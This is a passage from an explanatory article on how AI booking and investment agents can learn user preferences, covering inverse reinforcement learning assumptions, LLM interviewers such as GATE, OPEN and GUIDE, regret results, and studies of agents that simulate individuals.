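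The solution is to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these, but people use them all the time. When students' bids for a keyboard followed the last digits of their social security numbers, nobody concluded that having a high number made students want the keyboard more. A designer can build such judgments into a system, but may get them wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the most common behavioural models in this field. They work out how ambiguous the reward function remains under each model and how far a person can depart from the model before the system draws false conclusions.

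Answering a question is also behaviour, so questions have this problem too. A system that is told "I'd rather arrive late" has to assume that the traveller understood the gamble and answered according to her preferences. But the designer can choose a setting for the question that makes this assumption more plausible. The system can offer two clearly described options with no time pressure, and ask again in different words if the answer is surprising. It can't control the conditions under which she made a booking last March, when her employer may have been paying.

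### Language models as interviewers

Language models have made questions easier to answer. In 2023 Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues introduced GATE, a framework in which a model asks the user questions in ordinary language to work out what she wants. GATE did not explicitly track the model's uncertainty about her preferences. Handa and colleagues added this tracking in 2024 in a system called OPEN. Its language model lists features that might matter in a decision, and a separate program tracks how likely different weights on those features are and picks the most informative comparison to ask about.

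Other researchers trained models to ask better questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, started from written profiles of film viewers. A large model ordered each profile from general tastes to specific ones and wrote a question for each item. The researchers then removed the items one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty. They trained a smaller model to reverse this process by producing the next question from a partly filled profile. It learned to ask about genres before directors, and directors before special effects.

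When the trained model could ask a simulated viewer up to ten questions, it recovered much more of the hidden profile, and its score on a common 0-to-1 measure of text overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.68. But a question about special effects can raise the score even if the answer would not change which film the system recommends.

### How GUIDE turns remarks into evidence

Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, combine a language model with explicit probabilities. Their system recommends investment portfolios, and it works in six steps:

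1. Before any conversation, a program searches a national survey of investors for patterns, such as older people planning over shorter periods. A developer can accept, change or reject each one.
2. The system starts with 200 possible sets of weights for the new investor. Each set says how much she cares about dimensions such as risk or fees, and a portfolio's utility is the weighted sum of its scores on them.
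3. In the first few turns, the language model listens for dimensions that are missing. The system adds one only if it corresponds to measured features of the portfolios and covers something new.
4. The survey patterns then adjust the 200 sets, and several kinds of question compete. She might have to compare two portfolios, say which of two dimensions matters more, or confirm a strict limit. The language model puts the winning question into words.
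5. After each answer, sets of weights that made the answer likely gain probability and the others lose it.
6. When the ranking of portfolios has settled, the system tests its favourite with a few hard comparisons and then recommends it.

Free text also goes through step 5. Suppose a system assigns equal probability to a traveller's u being 0.9 or 0.4, and she writes that she can't face another night at an airport. If the language model estimates that this remark is three times as likely from someone with a u of 0.9 as from someone with a u of 0.4, the probabilities become 75% and 25%. Her average u rises from 0.65 to 0.775, and the system switches from flight B to flight A without asking her anything. The factor of three is the model's estimate, so a misread remark could lead to the wrong flight. GUIDE limits how far a single remark can shift the probabilities.

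GUIDE compares questions by expected information gain, the average reduction in its uncertainty about the ranking of portfolios. Unlike the value of information, this measure ignores how much utility is at stake. If a traveller's u is equally likely to be 0.69 or 0.71, asking which it is removes all uncertainty about the ranking of flights A and B but improves her expected utility by only 0.005.

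Tiwari and colleagues tested the system on five simulated investors, who chose among 75 portfolios. The table shows the average regret after 1, 5 and 15 turns. In PEBOL, another system from 2024, a language model asks yes-or-no questions.

| System | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE with comparisons only, no survey patterns, no new dimensions | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
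| The same, plus survey patterns | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.081 |
| The same, plus survey patterns and new dimensions | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the good start to both the survey patterns and the new dimensions. But the survey patterns alone made no difference, and regret fell sharply only when the language model could also propose dimensions. The model's most useful contribution may therefore have been identifying what the investor cared about rather than supplying general knowledge about investors. The wider range of questions helped slightly at first but did harm later, when extra questions disturbed an already good estimate. In normal use, the system is meant to stop before then.

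The comparison with OPEN and PEBOL favors GUIDE because it ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the other two used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. GUIDE's lead over language models that simply interviewed the investor was less consistent. It reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors and was competitive for the others. The simulated investors also had the additive utility functions that GUIDE assumes, and no published test of GUIDE has yet involved real people.

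### Can a model answer for the user?

A language model with enough information about someone could answer GUIDE's questions for them. The best evidence for this is *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, in which Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and used each interview to create an agent that answered as that person. People change some of their answers when asked again two weeks later, so the researchers divided each agent's accuracy by the consistency of the person's own answers. A score of 1 means that the agent predicts a person's answers as well as the person's own answers two weeks apart predict each other. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the agents scored 0.83 on a general social survey, and 0.86 when they were also given other survey answers.

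An agent given only facts such as age and sex scored 0.74 on the same survey, so the interview added 0.09. The interview-based agents scored 0.66 on economic games, which are closer to the trade-offs an agent has to make with a user's money. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, cautions in an introduction to the work that such agents are still some way from being reliable.

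An agent can also score well while knowing little about the individual, because people agree on so many questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large preregistered study, found that models of particular people captured how those people think only minimally better than "empty personas" did. The models' answers varied too little from person to person and were more rational and better informed than the real ones. In Wang and Siu's *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery* (2026), agents based on interviews with office workers judged ideas for new products. Their answers matched the spread of opinion in the group, but not the opinions of the individual workers. Similarly, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that on personality tests, models that had read a person's writing often stayed close to the population average, which keeps the average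 error low but misses anyone unusual.

If half of all travellers have a u of 0.9 and half have 0.4, a booking agent could reproduce that split perfectly across a thousand simulated travellers and still not know which flight to book for its user.

Memory of earlier conversations modestly improves a model's predictions of what a person will say. In *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models predicted what 188 people would say later in an interview. Another model graded each prediction from 0 (contradictory or irrelevant) to 1 (the same content in similar detail). Giving the models the earlier part of the interview and the person's screening answers raised the score by 0.06 to 0.09, depending on the model.

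How the agent stores its memories also matters. A short summary of concrete facts scored 0.264, and a summary of general traits only scored 0.248. The person's full, unedited words did better than either. When space was limited, a selection of the person's own sentences beat a written summary of the same length, though keeping the most recent sentences worked about as well. An agent that records "values comfort" after a long conversation about hotels may be discarding details it will need. But even the best approach scored only 0.32, slightly below the score for a reply that is broadly in the right direction but has different core content.

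### Trusting an agent one helped to design

A user could make up for such errors by checking how the agent describes her. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tested this with 12 people in Britain and agents meant to express those people's views on household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, each participant corrected the description, answered three test questions and saw how their agent answered them. If the agent's answers were wrong, the description was revised and the agent tried again. Later, the participant and the agent separately answered questions about new situations.

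Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, and one agreed somewhat. The separate answers were much less encouraging, since some agents took the same side as their person every time but at least one almost never did. The agents always took a side, usually strongly, even though people sometimes chose "neither". Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides on slowing electric car charging while renewable power was scarce, the agent was in favour and the person was against. The agents' reasons concerned the needs of the grid, while the people worried about having a car when they needed one.

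Agents and people agreed most where people mostly agreed with each other, and in those cases an agent needs little information about the person it represents. Participants couldn't see this because each saw only her own agent. Fell suggests that taking part encouraged too much trust, because the interview usually ended with the agent giving a good answer, vague descriptions can seem more personal than they are, and people tend to value things they helped make. Some participants also preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds, which raised agreement without the agent learning anything.

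The study had 12 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. Their views on unfamiliar questions may also have shifted between the interview and the later survey. Still, in Ellis and Huang's much larger experiment, people could not tell which agent predicted them better. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows what she wants. A better check is to have her make a few new choices before she sees the agent's, and count how often they match.

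### Fewer questions, or none

A language model's guess about a user's utilities can improve an agent's choices but still achieve less than asking would. In the population split evenly between a u of 0.9 and a u of 0.4, booking flight B for everyone is worth 0.7 on average, and asking each traveller first is worth 0.8. Suppose a model guesses each traveller's group and is right 74% of the time in both groups. When it guesses 0.9, flight A is worth 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.4 = 0.77, so the agent books A. When it guesses 0.4, the agent books B. The average is 0.735, so guessing achieves about a third of the improvement that asking would, and asking would add another 0.065.

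If a question lowers the traveller's utility by 0.02 through lost time and annoyance, the agent should book A without asking only if the guess is right at least 93% of the time, and B only if it is right at least 90% of the time. None of the studies of individual prediction comes close to showing such accuracy on choices where people disagree. The agent can use a model's guess to choose its first question and skip some later ones, but the guess removes the need to ask only where a mistake would do very little harm.

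An instruction can completely replace a question if it states a limit that the traveller would keep to at any price. "Aisle seat" is often not such a limit. She might take a middle seat to save $300, so the agent still has to find out how much the aisle is worth to her. A past choice can also replace a question if it settled the same trade-off in similar circumstances. If she booked flight A for herself when B had a 70% chance of arriving on time, the agent can book A again without asking when B's chance is 60%, but not when it is 80%.
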